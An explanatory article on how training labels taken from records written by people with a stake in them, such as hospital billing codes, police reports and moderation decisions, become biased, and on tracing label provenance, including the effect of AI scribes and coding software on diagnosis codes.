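# Training on labels written by people with a stake in how events are described

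## How a record written for one purpose becomes a training label

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples that already come with an answer. A developer assembles cases, such as patients with their ages, test results and prescriptions, and attaches a label to each one ("has diabetes", "does not"). A program then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as they can, and the developer applies the model to cases that have no label. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so if they are wrong in some regular way, the model scores better by reproducing the mistake.

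Writing labels from scratch costs money, so developers often take them from existing records, such as diagnosis codes on hospital bills, arrest reports, audit findings and moderators' decisions to delete posts. The label author is the person, organisation or program whose description of an event becomes the label. Label authors wrote these records for other purposes, and many have a stake in them, meaning they gain or lose depending on how they describe the event. For example, a hospital's payment depends on the diagnosis code it records, and police officers have to justify a search in their report.

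Machine-learning papers still tend to call labels "ground truth". *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes a use of that phrase in which ground truth is whatever category the labellers gave an item, with no claim about the world. It is safer to distinguish the recorded label, which is what the label author wrote down, from the target, which is what the developer wants the model to predict (choosing a target is a separate problem).

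Language models are also trained on labels that record people's preferences. In preference training, developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use the choices to steer the model towards the kind of answer people pick. They usually start by fitting a reward model, a separate model that gives every answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the reward model assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(r₁−r₂)) to a rater preferring the first. The developers fit it by choosing scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. The score reflects anything the raters consistently favour, whatever their reason, so a rater with something to gain from the model's answers is a label author with a stake, just as a hospital is.

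### What Garfinkel found in the clinic's files

The classic account of why working records disappoint people who reuse them is a work of sociology, Garfinkel's (2000) *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, the German translation of a chapter he wrote with Egon Bittner for a 1967 book. His team spent several years trying to learn what criteria a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles used to choose its patients. They planned to have closely supervised coders extract the answers from the patients' folders. This went so badly that the team brought in sociology graduates and encouraged them to infer what the folders did not state.

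Across 661 cases, the coders could find the patient's sex in nearly every folder and age in 91%, but occupation in only 39%. The folders held even less information on matters closer to the research question. Coders found nothing about the patient's motivation for therapy in 32% of cases and a direct statement of it in 28%. Fewer than 10% of the folders showed whether the staff had planned or improvised the intake conference.

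Clinic files have gaps partly because some information is expensive to collect. Staff can record age and sex at a glance, but a work history takes an interview, and clinics have fixed budgets. Garfinkel thought that money for more clerks would not solve the problem, because the same gaps turned up in clinic after clinic and survived attempts at reform. He explained them by distinguishing two ways of reading a file. An actuarial reading treats it like a record of instalment payments, from which anyone who knows the rules can work out the same balance. A contractual reading treats it as material a clinician could later use to show a court or supervisor that clinic and patient had dealt with each other properly. Staff assembled the files for the second use, and the files served it well, so Garfinkel thought that calling them careless explained very little.

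*The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* (Berg and Bowker, 1996) quotes a 1979 textbook on medical records that says entries in the record make up a legal document, which demonstrates that the patient needed a service and that the proper person provided the correct one in the proper manner.

A training pipeline uses records in a purely actuarial way, applying one rule to every file. It has none of the background that Garfinkel thought a competent reader needs: who the people in the file are, who wrote the entries, and how the clinic was running at the time. Gaps in the files are not random, because staff fill in what they may later have to defend. Labels from different years may not be comparable, because a change in clinic procedure can alter what a term on a form means even if the printed form stays the same. Stricter forms can make matters worse. Garfinkel describes a clinician who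 knows that neither "yes" nor "no" fits the case but ticks one anyway because he wants to be useful to the researcher.

Rawls (2008), in *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, insists that Garfinkel studied the shared methods by which people make their work intelligible to one another, and did not explain social order by individual interests. So the clinic study supports the claim that a record's purpose shapes its content. The claim that money or blame pushes labels in a particular direction needs separate evidence. Rawls also describes a study of British doctors whose notes ran to two or three lines, and who could put a patient's complaint in quotation marks to tell colleagues not to take it seriously. A program that extracted the complaint as a label would reverse the doctor's judgement, even though nobody had a stake in making the label wrong.

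### Where a stake gets in

A stake can affect whether anyone makes a record at all, which category the label author picks, and how the author tells the story.

The clearest cases of missing records come from police work. Trace (2002), in *What is Recorded is Never Simply 'What Happened'*, reviews research on law-enforcement files, including Albert Meehan's study of an American suburb where residents wanted their children kept out of court. Officers there arrested fewer juveniles and noted what they saw on small cards that never left the department. Meehan reported that such practices led to very different official rates in towns with apparently equal levels of juvenile deviance. A model trained on the official records would partly learn which towns officially recorded juvenile deviance.

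Selective labels are labels that exist only for the cases someone chose to test, search, investigate or report. They are common, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from diagnosis, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit, financial auditing and content moderation. A stake matters when it changes who gets tested or reported, but selection also happens without one. A doctor who orders a test only on suspicion of disease is acting properly, yet the data still reflect that suspicion. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) cites a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did.

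The choice of category is where payment usually acts. Many hospitals employ staff to improve doctors' notes so that the notes yield more detailed and accurate administrative data, an occupation that Pine and Bossen, in *Good organizational reasons for better medical records*, describe. MedStar Health's *Performance Improvement & Analytics Case Study* explains the queries that such teams send to doctors about ambiguous or incomplete notes: they support accurate codes, a fair picture of how ill the patient is, and compliant billing. A query of this sort can easily make a code truer. But imagine a hospital that sent queries only where a firmer diagnosis would raise the payment. Every doctor could answer honestly and the codes would still drift upwards, because nobody would be asking about the diagnoses that ought to come off. (MedStar Health describes no such policy.)

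The account of an event can change while its category stays the same. Trace quotes fieldwork by John Van Maanen in which a sergeant told an officer to write that a suspect had kicked him in the face *before* entering the patrol wagon, because otherwise a brutality complaint was certain. The sergeant was satisfied after two rewrites. If a developer later asks annotators or a language model to read such reports and label whether the force was justified, the labels will reflect the rewritten account.

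Not every record can be shaped this much by its author's interests. Nancy Cochran and colleagues, whose work Trace also discusses, named two properties that let a record serve its author's goals: categories so ambiguous that no physical check can settle whether an entry is right, and entries that the author is free to make or leave out. Only records that leave virtually no judgement to their author are safe from this influence.

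### Carelessness, disagreement and lies

An author has a stake in a record if, given the same evidence, they would have written something else under a different reward. A clerk's typing error doesn't meet this test, because the clerk would have hit the wrong key under any payment rule. Nor does a disagreement between two doctors with nothing to gain, who may read the same scan differently because the scan is unclear or the disease is vaguely defined.

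A high error rate alone isn't enough to tell which of these is the cause. Berg and Bowker cite a 1970 study from Stockholm in which autopsies showed that the final cause of death was wrong in 25% of the cases marked "certain" and 45% of those marked "probable". They also report that the coders who process French death certificates have favourite codes, and that the use of one of these produced an "epidemic" of a clotting disorder in the 1970s. Habit can evidently bias labels in one direction even when nobody obviously gains from it.

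People with a stake in a record can also distort it without setting out to deceive. Berg and Bowker reject the idea that hospital staff are covering things up; accounts become tidy through small steps in the ordinary working day. Trainee doctors ask the nurses what to prescribe, then fill in the order form as if the decision had been their own. Nurses may skip the blood-pressure reading for a patient who has been in hospital for several days and copy yesterday's figure. That entry is false, but the nurse makes it to save a few minutes, and the patient looks steadier on paper although nobody has checked.

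Honest disagreement and stakes also overlap more in practice than the definitions suggest. Disinterested people would disagree about borderline cases, so an author with a stake can choose the answer that benefits them and defend it in good conscience. Much of the distortion probably occurs in these cases.

### Two hospitals

An invented example shows what this does to a model. Hospitals A and B treat similar patients, and at each of them exactly 20% have a certain condition. An insurer pays A extra for every patient whose record carries the code for it. B gets nothing extra. A's staff search hard for the condition and code the doubtful cases; B's staff code it when they happen to think of it. The table gives the error matrix of each hospital, which is a list, for each true state, of the probability of each recorded label. (Real developers don't start out with such a table and have to estimate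 it.)

| True state of the patient | A codes the condition | A does not | B codes the condition | B does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 95% | 5% | 70% | 30% |
| Does not have it | 15% | 85% | 2% | 98% |

Suppose each hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the condition. A codes 190 of those 200 as having it, along with 120 of the 800 who don't, for a total of 310, or 31%. B codes 140 of the 200 and 16 of the 800, for a total of 156, or 15.6%. A model that is trained on these codes and can tell the hospitals apart will predict that A's patients are about twice as likely to have the condition, though the true rate is 20% at both. The misreporting rate, which is the share of patients coded with the condition who don't have it, is 120 out of 310 at A, or 39%, and 16 out of 156 at B, or about 10%.

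Deleting the hospital's name from the data may not help, since postcodes or the layout of laboratory results can still identify it. B's codes are not a reliable benchmark, because although B has no reason to inflate them, it also has little reason to look for cases, and it misses 60 of its 200. A developer who scaled A's codes down to B's level would still have the wrong number of cases.

The usual way of testing a model hides this, because developers check its predictions against held-back records that the same people labelled. At A, a flawless diagnostician would contradict the code for 130 patients in every 1,000 (10 missed cases and 120 false ones) and score 87%, while a model that copied A's coding habits exactly would score 100%. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) argues that when labels come from operational processes, the score may reflect consistency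 with the labelling process more than true predictive validity.

### Why more labels do not help

Collecting more of A's records makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. The coded share will usually land within about 3 percentage points of 31% with 1,000 patients, and within about 0.3 points with 100,000, but the true share is 20%.

The other natural remedy is to ask more people, but whether this works depends on why they err. Suppose several people estimate the same quantity, and each person's error is the sum of a shared bias b and an independent random part with mean zero and variance σ². The average of m estimates then has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/m, so adding people reduces the random error but not the shared bias.

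Yes-or-no labels behave similarly. Suppose three coders at A read the chart of a patient who doesn't have the condition, and each has a 15% chance of coding it. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time, and with five coders under 3%. If they all apply the same generous reading to the same doubtful charts, the vote is wrong 15% of the time, whether there are three coders or fifty. The coders will also agree perfectly, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign of quality.

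Random error also does some damage when each case has a single label. If clerks at both hospitals recorded the wrong answer 10% of the time, in either direction, both hospitals would code the same 26% of patients. Sick patients would still be coded more often than well ones, so with enough data a model would still rank patients correctly, and more independent readings of the same charts would reduce the error. In the original example, the damage comes from errors that depend on the hospital, and the patient's hospital is information available to the model. The codes alone can't reveal these errors, because Hospital A would also produce 310 codes per 1,000 patients if 310 of them had the condition and its staff made no mistakes.

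## Deciding what the model should predict

Whether Hospital A's codes are wrong depends on what the model is meant to predict. They are excellent labels for an insurer budgeting for next year, because it will pay out on codes and needs a model that predicts 31% of A's patients will have one. They are poor labels for a clinic looking for untreated sick people, which needs a model that predicts 20%.

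A developer can choose among four kinds of target. The simplest is the event itself, such as whether the patient has the disease or whether the company misstated its profits. This is the right target when someone will act on the event, for example by treating the disease. The recorded label is then only evidence about the event.

The model could instead predict what a particular author would write. A site that wants to know how many posts its moderators will delete next month should predict their deletions, including the mistaken ones. A tool that drafts bills may properly predict codes, because it has to produce them. But if the developer trains it on A's history, it will also propose A's false codes, and an honest hospital would want the codes that the coding rules support.

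The target is therefore a judgement under a rule, like whether a post breaks a site's policy or whether an officer's use of force was justified. No laboratory test can settle such questions, so the best available answer is what a competent person would decide when applying the rule.

Finally, the model can predict how reasonable judgements are distributed. If six in ten readers find a joke insulting and no rule settles the matter, the model should output 60%. A majority label of "insulting" discards the other four readers' judgements.

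The choice of target also affects which inputs the model should have. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that the decision to include a predictor depends on what the developer assumes about the link between the recorded label and the true one. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals. A model given the hospital as an input predicts 31% at A and 15.6% at B, which matches the rates of codes exactly but misses the rates of the condition by 11 and 4.4 percentage points. A model without that input predicts the average, 23.3%, for everyone, and misses by only 3.3 points at each hospital. This is partly luck, since the errors in A's codes and B's run in opposite directions. A developer who picks inputs by testing on held-back codes will keep the hospital in, which makes the estimates of the condition worse. *Hierarchical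 Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows more generally that if the error in a label is correlated with a predictor, the model's prediction errors can be correlated with it too.

### How a stroke gets into the data

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, argue that health data are unusual because they measure both the inputs and the outcome imperfectly. Economists call it moral hazard when people use more of something because someone else bears the cost, as insured patients may do with medical care. A model trained on the resulting records could reproduce existing errors, or even magnify them.

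*Lost in Thought* (2017), an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, uses an imagined algorithm to explain the problem. The algorithm is meant to predict which emergency patients are at high risk of stroke. A stroke enters the data only if the patient seeks care, a doctor orders a test and someone decides to call the result a stroke. The algorithm would therefore predict this chain of decisions rather than whether part of the brain has lost its blood supply.

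In an invented example, two groups each have 10 strokes per 1,000 people. In the first group, 90% of people who have a stroke go to hospital, doctors test 90% of those, and 95% of the tests lead to a recorded stroke, which gives 7.7 recorded strokes per 1,000. In the second, 60% go to hospital, doctors test 70% of those, and again 95% of the tests lead to a recorded stroke, which gives 4.0. A model that fits these records well will rate the first group's risk at nearly double the second's. If doctors then use the score to decide whom to test, they will test the first group even more, and the gap in next year's records will be wider. The model's inputs have the same flaw. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has few recorded risk factors as well as a lower chance of a recorded stroke, so both the inputs and the labels make them look healthy.

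*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) measures the effect of this kind of mismatch by comparing models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on laboratory measurements. It counts how many people with a positive laboratory result each model would find if a clinic tested the highest-scoring 10%. With gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, the models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of poor kidney function and 29% fewer of anaemia. To find each case of anaemia, a clinic would need 15 tests using the model trained on recorded diagnoses, 11 using the model trained on measurements and 33 if it tested people at random. Training on cases identified by either a recorded diagnosis or a positive laboratory result closed part of the gap. The paper attributes the problem to delay in recognising disease, which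 can happen even when nobody has a stake in the diagnosis, so these figures don't estimate how payment affects diagnosis codes.

One remedy is to predict a more direct measurement of the body. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a talk about blocked heart arteries in emergency patients, Obermeyer tells developers to ask which variable the model is predicting, and suggests candidates such as troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) or a particular change on the electrocardiogram. A troponin result doesn't depend on the doctor's opinion of the diagnosis, but the doctor still decides whether to order the test, so untested patients have no label.

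### Five sources of mismatch

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) provide a general framework for labels that stand in for something else. They write Y* for the target and Y for the recorded label, which they call a proxy. X is the information the model has, Z is information only the human decision-maker has, and D is the decision. They connect these variables in a causal diagram, where an arrow from D to Y means the decision affects the recorded label. They use the diagram to identify five sources of mismatch.

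| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Y differs systematically from Y* | A developer uses re-arrest to stand for reoffending |
| Intervention effects | The decision changed the outcome | Tutoring helps a struggling student to pass, so the student looks like a low risk |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | Only defendants whom a court releases can fail to appear for trial |
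| Selection bias | X or Z influenced past decisions, so the outcome data over-represent some groups and under-represent others | Models predict re-arrest less well for groups to whom courts often denied bail |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | A caller tells a social worker something that never reaches the database |

Measurement error can occur in any task. The other four arise only where the decision affects the outcome, so they don't arise when people guess the number of jelly beans in a jar. In practice, decisions commonly do affect outcomes, because people usually want a prediction in order to change what happens. Hospital A's false codes are measurement error. If A's staff also treat everyone they code, the later health of those patients partly reflects the treatment, and anyone modeling their outcomes has to account for intervention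 effects too.

Guerdan and colleagues then divide model building into measurement and prediction. In the measurement step, the developer specifies a formula for estimating the target from the available data, such as Ŷ* = F(X, D, Y). In the prediction step, the developer trains a model to predict Ŷ* from X. Testing on held-back cases checks only the prediction step. The data don't contain Y*, so the developer can't learn F from them in the ordinary way and has to assume a formula and defend it. Developers who never write one down are usually assuming that the recorded label is the target. Guerdan and colleagues found that 66 of 72 experiments on people making decisions with a model's help relied on this assumption, and also on the assumptions that the human knew nothing the model didn't and that decisions had no effect on outcomes.

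They suggest several ways to defend a formula. A developer can work out how large the measurement error would have to be to overturn a conclusion, or add known errors to artificial data and check whether the method still works. They also recommend testing a model trained on one proxy against other proxies for the same target. This is weaker evidence when the proxies share an author, since A's codes and A's written diagnoses could both rise with the payment. The easiest check is the Oracle Test, which they take from Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues. The developer imagines a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and asks what concerns remain. For A, that model would reproduce every false or missing code.

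### Asking about facts and asking about rules

When a model is meant to judge whether something breaks a rule, developers may collect the facts and apply the rule themselves. If a school bans high-sugar meals, for example, they can ask people whether each meal is high in sugar and have a program flag the violations. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same answers as asking people directly whether the rule was broken.

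The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and a set of guidelines for forum comments. Each code prohibited three features. For each one, they took 2,000 photographs or short texts and recruited labellers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Twenty people per item said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of the features. Another twenty people saw the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

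In all four settings, people asked for descriptions were more likely to give answers that implied a violation than people asked for direct judgements. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals whose descriptions had drawn at least 20% disagreement, the figure was 63%.

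Arithmetic could explain part of this. If a person wrongly ticks each of three features 5% of the time, independently, then a rule that any one feature is enough will produce a false violation 14% of the time. But people who were only describing the items also reported 11 of the study's 12 individual features more often, which arithmetic can't explain. Lack of context doesn't seem to be the reason either. The researchers told another group what the descriptions were for (whether the clothes could be worn to an office or school, for example), and a significant gap remained. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation because a wrong finding might harm someone, whereas a wrong description would only be inaccurate.

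Models reproduced the difference. Those trained on descriptions classified too many items as violations, and their accuracy fell as much as it would have if the researchers had randomised 20–40% of the labels or removed 50–95% of the data.

These labellers had no obvious stake in invented rules about dogs and lunches, so the wording of the question was enough to shift their labels. People who were judging also ticked fewer features, so the grounds that a moderator lists after a decision probably aren't a neutral list of what the post contained, which is a problem for anyone who extracts facts from such records. It is less clear which labels a developer should prefer. Balagopalan and colleagues count the direct judgement as correct because such systems are meant to reproduce human judgements, but they leave open whether people should settle the facts first. A school that wanted to stop every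 sugary lunch might reasonably choose the stricter labels.

### Whether each case has one right label

Many of the features in that experiment were matters of degree, such as how large a dog has to be to count as large. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling and concludes that searching for a single correct label is often a mistake. It objects to treating labellers as noisy instruments that all measure the same thing, because a majority vote then discards the answers of people who have noticed something real. It cites evidence that labellers are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and that men's ratings of street safety miss risks that women experience. A developer who wants to predict how safe a street feels would therefore make the labels worse by averaging away the women's answers.

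Some labels, however, are false. A patient's blood either contains enough haemoglobin or it doesn't, and a labeller of any background is wrong to say that Venus is farther from the Sun than Earth. Preserving such disagreement would only teach a model to be unsure about settled matters.

Neither side needs to deny the other's clearest cases. The difficulty is with tasks in between, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to find out which view fits a given task. They start by assuming a single truth. When labeller i labels item j on occasion t, the result is

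Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true label, and βⱼ is error due to the item, such as a blurred photograph. ρᵢ covers the labeller's stable tendencies, such as strictness or a lack of expertise, and σᵢⱼₜ covers passing states such as tiredness. (When the labels are categories, the sum determines the probability of a correct label.) To allow for several legitimate readings, they replace μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, which represents what the labeller believes to be correct. δᵢⱼ is the stable difference between this labeller's reading of the item and the shared one.

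Chew and colleagues' test uses a dataset in which labellers also judged one another's answers. Four people read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. Two months later they assessed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without being told whose they were. Chew and colleagues modelled the log-odds that a judge would approve a label as a constant plus separate effects for the labeller, the judge, the item and the pairing of labeller and judge. If the items account for most of the variation, people probably share one standard and find some cases hard, but if stable differences between people and between pairs account for most of it, several standards are more likely.

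The variances were 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for labellers. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but these numbers support that only weakly. In their ideal profile for individual truths, the labeller and pairing variances are far above the item variance, but here both are far below it. The judges differed, but there were only four, and one person can be stricter than another while applying the same standard.

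The labellers' later judgments of their own answers are better evidence. How often people rejected their earlier answers varied greatly from person to person but hardly at all from item to item. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, although ambiguity was itself measured from patterns in the labels. Yet the odds that people later rejected their own answers were about a third lower on these items. The labellers seem to have had their own readings and kept to them. Chew and colleagues caution that particular people could also agree with each other consistently because they used the same shortcut or had the same training.

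### An author who knows the truth and writes something else

The measurement model assumes that labellers are trying to record what they believe. A coder at Hospital A violates this assumption if they can see that a chart doesn't support the paid code but enter it anyway. They have read the chart correctly and understand the condition in the usual way. If they did this for every diagnosis, ρᵢ could absorb it as a stable tendency, but the payment is tied to one condition, so the incentive varies from item to item. The model would need another term for what author i gains by labelling item j in a particular way.

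Without that term, dishonesty can look like a difference of perspective. Suppose two coders from A and two from B assess each other's work as the four labellers did. A's coders approve A's generous codes, and B's coders reject many of them. The test would find strong effects for particular pairings, which would suggest two interpretive communities, even if all four coders privately agreed about every patient. Asking the coders to review their own entries two months later wouldn't help, because a coder who still works for A has the same reason to defend the code.

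Munir and colleagues do recognise that labellers can write something other than what they think. They describe data workers who comply with the client instead of giving their honest judgement, to avoid losing income. Here the stake produces agreement, as it does among A's coders.

Guerdan and colleagues' framework counts the false code as measurement error, but their diagram has no node for the person who wrote the label or for what that person gained. A faulty laboratory machine and a payment for diagnoses could produce identical gaps between Y and Y*. The false code is correct for only one of the four targets, predicting what this author would write, which is also roughly what a language model learns from text. For any other target, the developer needs to know why the label is false, because the machine will probably keep making the same error, while A's staff may change their coding as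 soon as the insurer changes its rates.

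## Tracing who wrote each label and what they stood to gain

To learn why a label is false, a developer usually has to find out where it came from. Label provenance is the documented chain from an event to its label: who observed the event, who wrote it down, who edited and coded the entry, and under what rules. A developer can establish it by tracing one label back to the event, then doing the same for a few dozen more from different sites and years.

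### Following one label back

In a dataset of births, a column called "anaemia" might contain a 1. The script that built the dataset should show which diagnosis codes count as a 1. Suppose the only one is D62, which American hospitals use for acute anaemia after bleeding. The code came from a bill, where a coder entered it, or accepted a program's suggestion, after looking at the notes and laboratory results. A doctor wrote the notes, or signed notes that software had drafted. The notes were based on a haemoglobin result and somebody's estimate of how much blood the mother lost.

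At each step, the developer lists every person or program that could have changed the label. The list includes the doctor who decided whether to order a blood count, the staff who send doctors queries about incomplete notes, the person who decided that D62 would define the column, and possibly the insurer. The American Hospital Association complains in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that some insurers use automated rules to pay for a lower level of care than the hospital billed, without reading the medical documentation. So a developer using insurance data has to check whether each row shows the claim as the hospital submitted it or as the insurer settled it, because the hospital and the insurer have opposite stakes.

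The developer also needs to know the payment rule in some detail. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) explains that American insurers mostly pay for a hospital stay according to its diagnosis-related group, a category with a set payment. Many of these categories have tiers, and a secondary diagnosis (a condition other than the main reason for the stay) can move the patient into a higher one. Adding D62 can therefore raise the payment for a patient giving birth, but it does not increase the payment if another complication has already put her in the same tier. Whether a coder has a stake in using a code can thus vary from patient to patient, which is useful for statistical tests.

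### Five questions about each author

For everyone on the list, the developer asks who pays them, who reads the record, which threshold matters, what they can be punished for and who checks the record. The table gives typical answers for four kinds of author. The details vary by country and employer, so a developer should treat the table as a starting point for interviews.

| | Clinician | Police officer | Financial auditor | Content moderator |
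|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A hospital or practice, which insurers pay partly by diagnosis or level of visit | The police department | The company under audit | The platform, often through a contractor |
| Who reads the record | Colleagues, coders, insurers, sometimes a court | Supervisors, prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges | Investors, lenders, regulators | Quality reviewers, and staff who handle appeals |
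| Which threshold matters | The diagnosis or detail that moves a case into a higher payment tier | Legal grounds for a stop, search, arrest or use of force | Whether an error is large enough to matter to investors, or the company may fail | Whether the post breaks a rule |
| What brings punishment | Unsupported codes, missing notes, harm to a patient | An unlawful search, a complaint, a contradiction in court | A missed misstatement; the client may also leave after an unwelcome opinion | Disagreement with the reviewer, or slow work |
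| Who checks | The hospital's compliance staff and insurers' auditors | Supervisors, and lawyers with access to video | A second partner and the audit regulator | Reviewers who grade a sample of decisions |

The threshold is often the best clue to where the labels will be wrong, because a small change in wording there has a large effect. Pay and the risk of punishment can favor different labels. An auditor who approves doubtful accounts keeps the client for now but risks a lawsuit if the company collapses. A moderator scored on agreement with a reviewer has a reason to guess what the reviewer would say, so high agreement between them is weak evidence that either applied the rule correctly.

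It also matters whether the checker shares the author's stake. A hospital's compliance staff work for the organisation that receives the money, although they also protect it from fraud penalties. An insurer's auditor works for the organisation that pays.

A developer should answer these questions for each record and the rule that applied to it, rather than once for each organisation. The American Hospital Association points out that many of the insurers that accuse hospitals of exaggerating have argued that their own members are unusually ill. Under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover mostly older Americans, the government pays insurers more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. The association cites a 2025 finding by Medicare's advisory commission that exaggerated coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. An insurer can therefore gain from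 an extra diagnosis in one dataset and lose from the same diagnosis in another.

### What each row of a dataset should carry

Most of this information is lost when someone exports a table of cases and labels. Keeping it would require a few more columns. The entries here are for an invented birth at a hospital that is paid more for some secondary diagnoses.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Author identifier | Coder 0417, a pseudonym that stays the same across records |
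| Role | Coder employed by the hospital |
| Dates | Birth on 3 March, code entered on 9 March |
| Payment rule in force | A qualifying secondary diagnosis raises the payment; no other such diagnosis on this bill |
| Edits | First version had no anaemia code; coder added D62 after the doctor answered a query |
| Drafting software | Name and version of the program that drafted the note, and of any program that suggested the code |

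The payment rule is probably the hardest to obtain, because it sits in contracts and not in the medical record. The developer may have to match each record to a contract by insurer and date. Edits are worth storing as whole earlier versions, since a note that merely says "amended" gives no idea of what changed. Identifiers carry a risk for the people behind them, so the list that connects pseudonyms to names should stay with the hospital. (Whether the model should see the author's identity in training is a separate decision. A developer can use these columns to examine the labels without making them inputs.)

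In the two-hospital example, the condition would appear twice as common at A to a developer who had only the codes, and the developer might look for a medical explanation. With a column showing that A's insurer pays for the code, the developer would know what to investigate first, although the payment wouldn't prove that the codes were false.

Existing documentation schemes cover some of this. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues published in 2021, asks a dataset's creators who funded it, who collected the data and how much they were paid, and whether the values were observed directly, reported by people themselves or inferred. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements (2018), designed for language data, cover the speakers, the annotators and the situation in which people produced the text. This includes the text's intended audience, which comes close to asking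 who reads the record. CrowdWorkSheets, which Mark Díaz and colleagues proposed in 2022, asks developers who use crowdworkers' labels how they framed the task, whom they recruited, on what platform and for what pay, and how they handled disagreement.

A careful developer could put the whole provenance of D62 into any of these documents, but none of them has a standard question about what an author gained by choosing one label over another. Asking about pay doesn't reveal this, because the hospital could truthfully answer that its coders earned an hourly wage without mentioning that the code raised the hospital's income. These schemes also mainly describe a dataset as a whole, whereas the stake in D62 varies from patient to patient. The five questions would be easy to add to a datasheet, but adding the columns would require cooperation from whoever holds the original records.

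### When software writes the first draft

Ambient AI scribes have made a doctor's signature weaker evidence than it used to be of who chose the words in a medical note. These programs turn conversations between doctor and patient into structured notes, which the doctor reviews and signs. Hospitals may then run coding software on the notes. According to Wennberg and colleagues, this software scans them together with laboratory results and the patient's list of known problems, and proposes further diagnoses or more severe codes.

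Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, reports a study that associated scribes with a modest saving in documentation time and longer notes. Longer notes give the coding software more text in which to find something billable. The doctor is still responsible for what they say. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, warns physicians that every note a scribe produces carries their signature and that lawyers and auditors have started to read these notes closely.

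The provenance record has to separate the program that proposed an entry from the person who accepted it. A reviewer can accept a suggestion with one click, but rejecting a plausible diagnosis takes some thought and may cost the hospital money, so even an honest reviewer with a full waiting room will probably let some doubtful suggestions through. A busy doctor may also never consider a diagnosis that the software didn't suggest. The company that sells the program has a stake in these entries too. Wennberg and colleagues quote a coding vendor advertising a five-to-one return on the hospital's investment from the first day, and a scribe vendor advertising an extra $13,000 a year per clinician.

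Drafting software also makes errors less independent, because a program's tendencies appear in every note it drafts. Two hospitals' labels may agree only because both hospitals bought the same product. The labels may also shift on the day a hospital installs the software or the vendor updates it, so the dataset should include the version number.

### The dispute over AI and hospital codes

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, produced the most prominent estimate of how these tools have affected diagnosis codes. In September 2026 it put the added cost to its member companies at $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. The News International's *AI tools for health generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (2026) reports that $653 million of this came from secondary diagnoses, and that the share of inpatient stays hospitals classified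 as medically complex rose from 37% to 40%. The association argued that patients hadn't become sicker, because treatment hadn't increased to match. For example, hospitals recorded many more cases of anaemia without giving more transfusions.

Wennberg and colleagues expanded on that argument in a March brief for the same insurers, using claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, the complex share of admissions rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. Sorting hospitals by growth guarantees some gap, since a few will always have grown faster by chance. They then looked at anaemia after childbirth, dividing hospitals by whether their use of D62 had grown by more than 30%.

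| Hospitals | Maternity admissions with D62, 2022 to 2025 | Maternity admissions with a transfusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in D62 | 4.0% to 12.3% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Slow or no growth | 7.9% to 8.2% | 1.1% to 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others. If the others coded at roughly the right rate, about half of the 8.3-point rise was catching up, and only the part above 8.2% looks excessive. Transfusions are also a crude check, because doctors transfuse patients who have lost a lot of blood and usually treat milder anaemia with iron. Transfusion rates would stay flat if the new codes were false, but also if they were true codes for mild cases that nobody used to write down.

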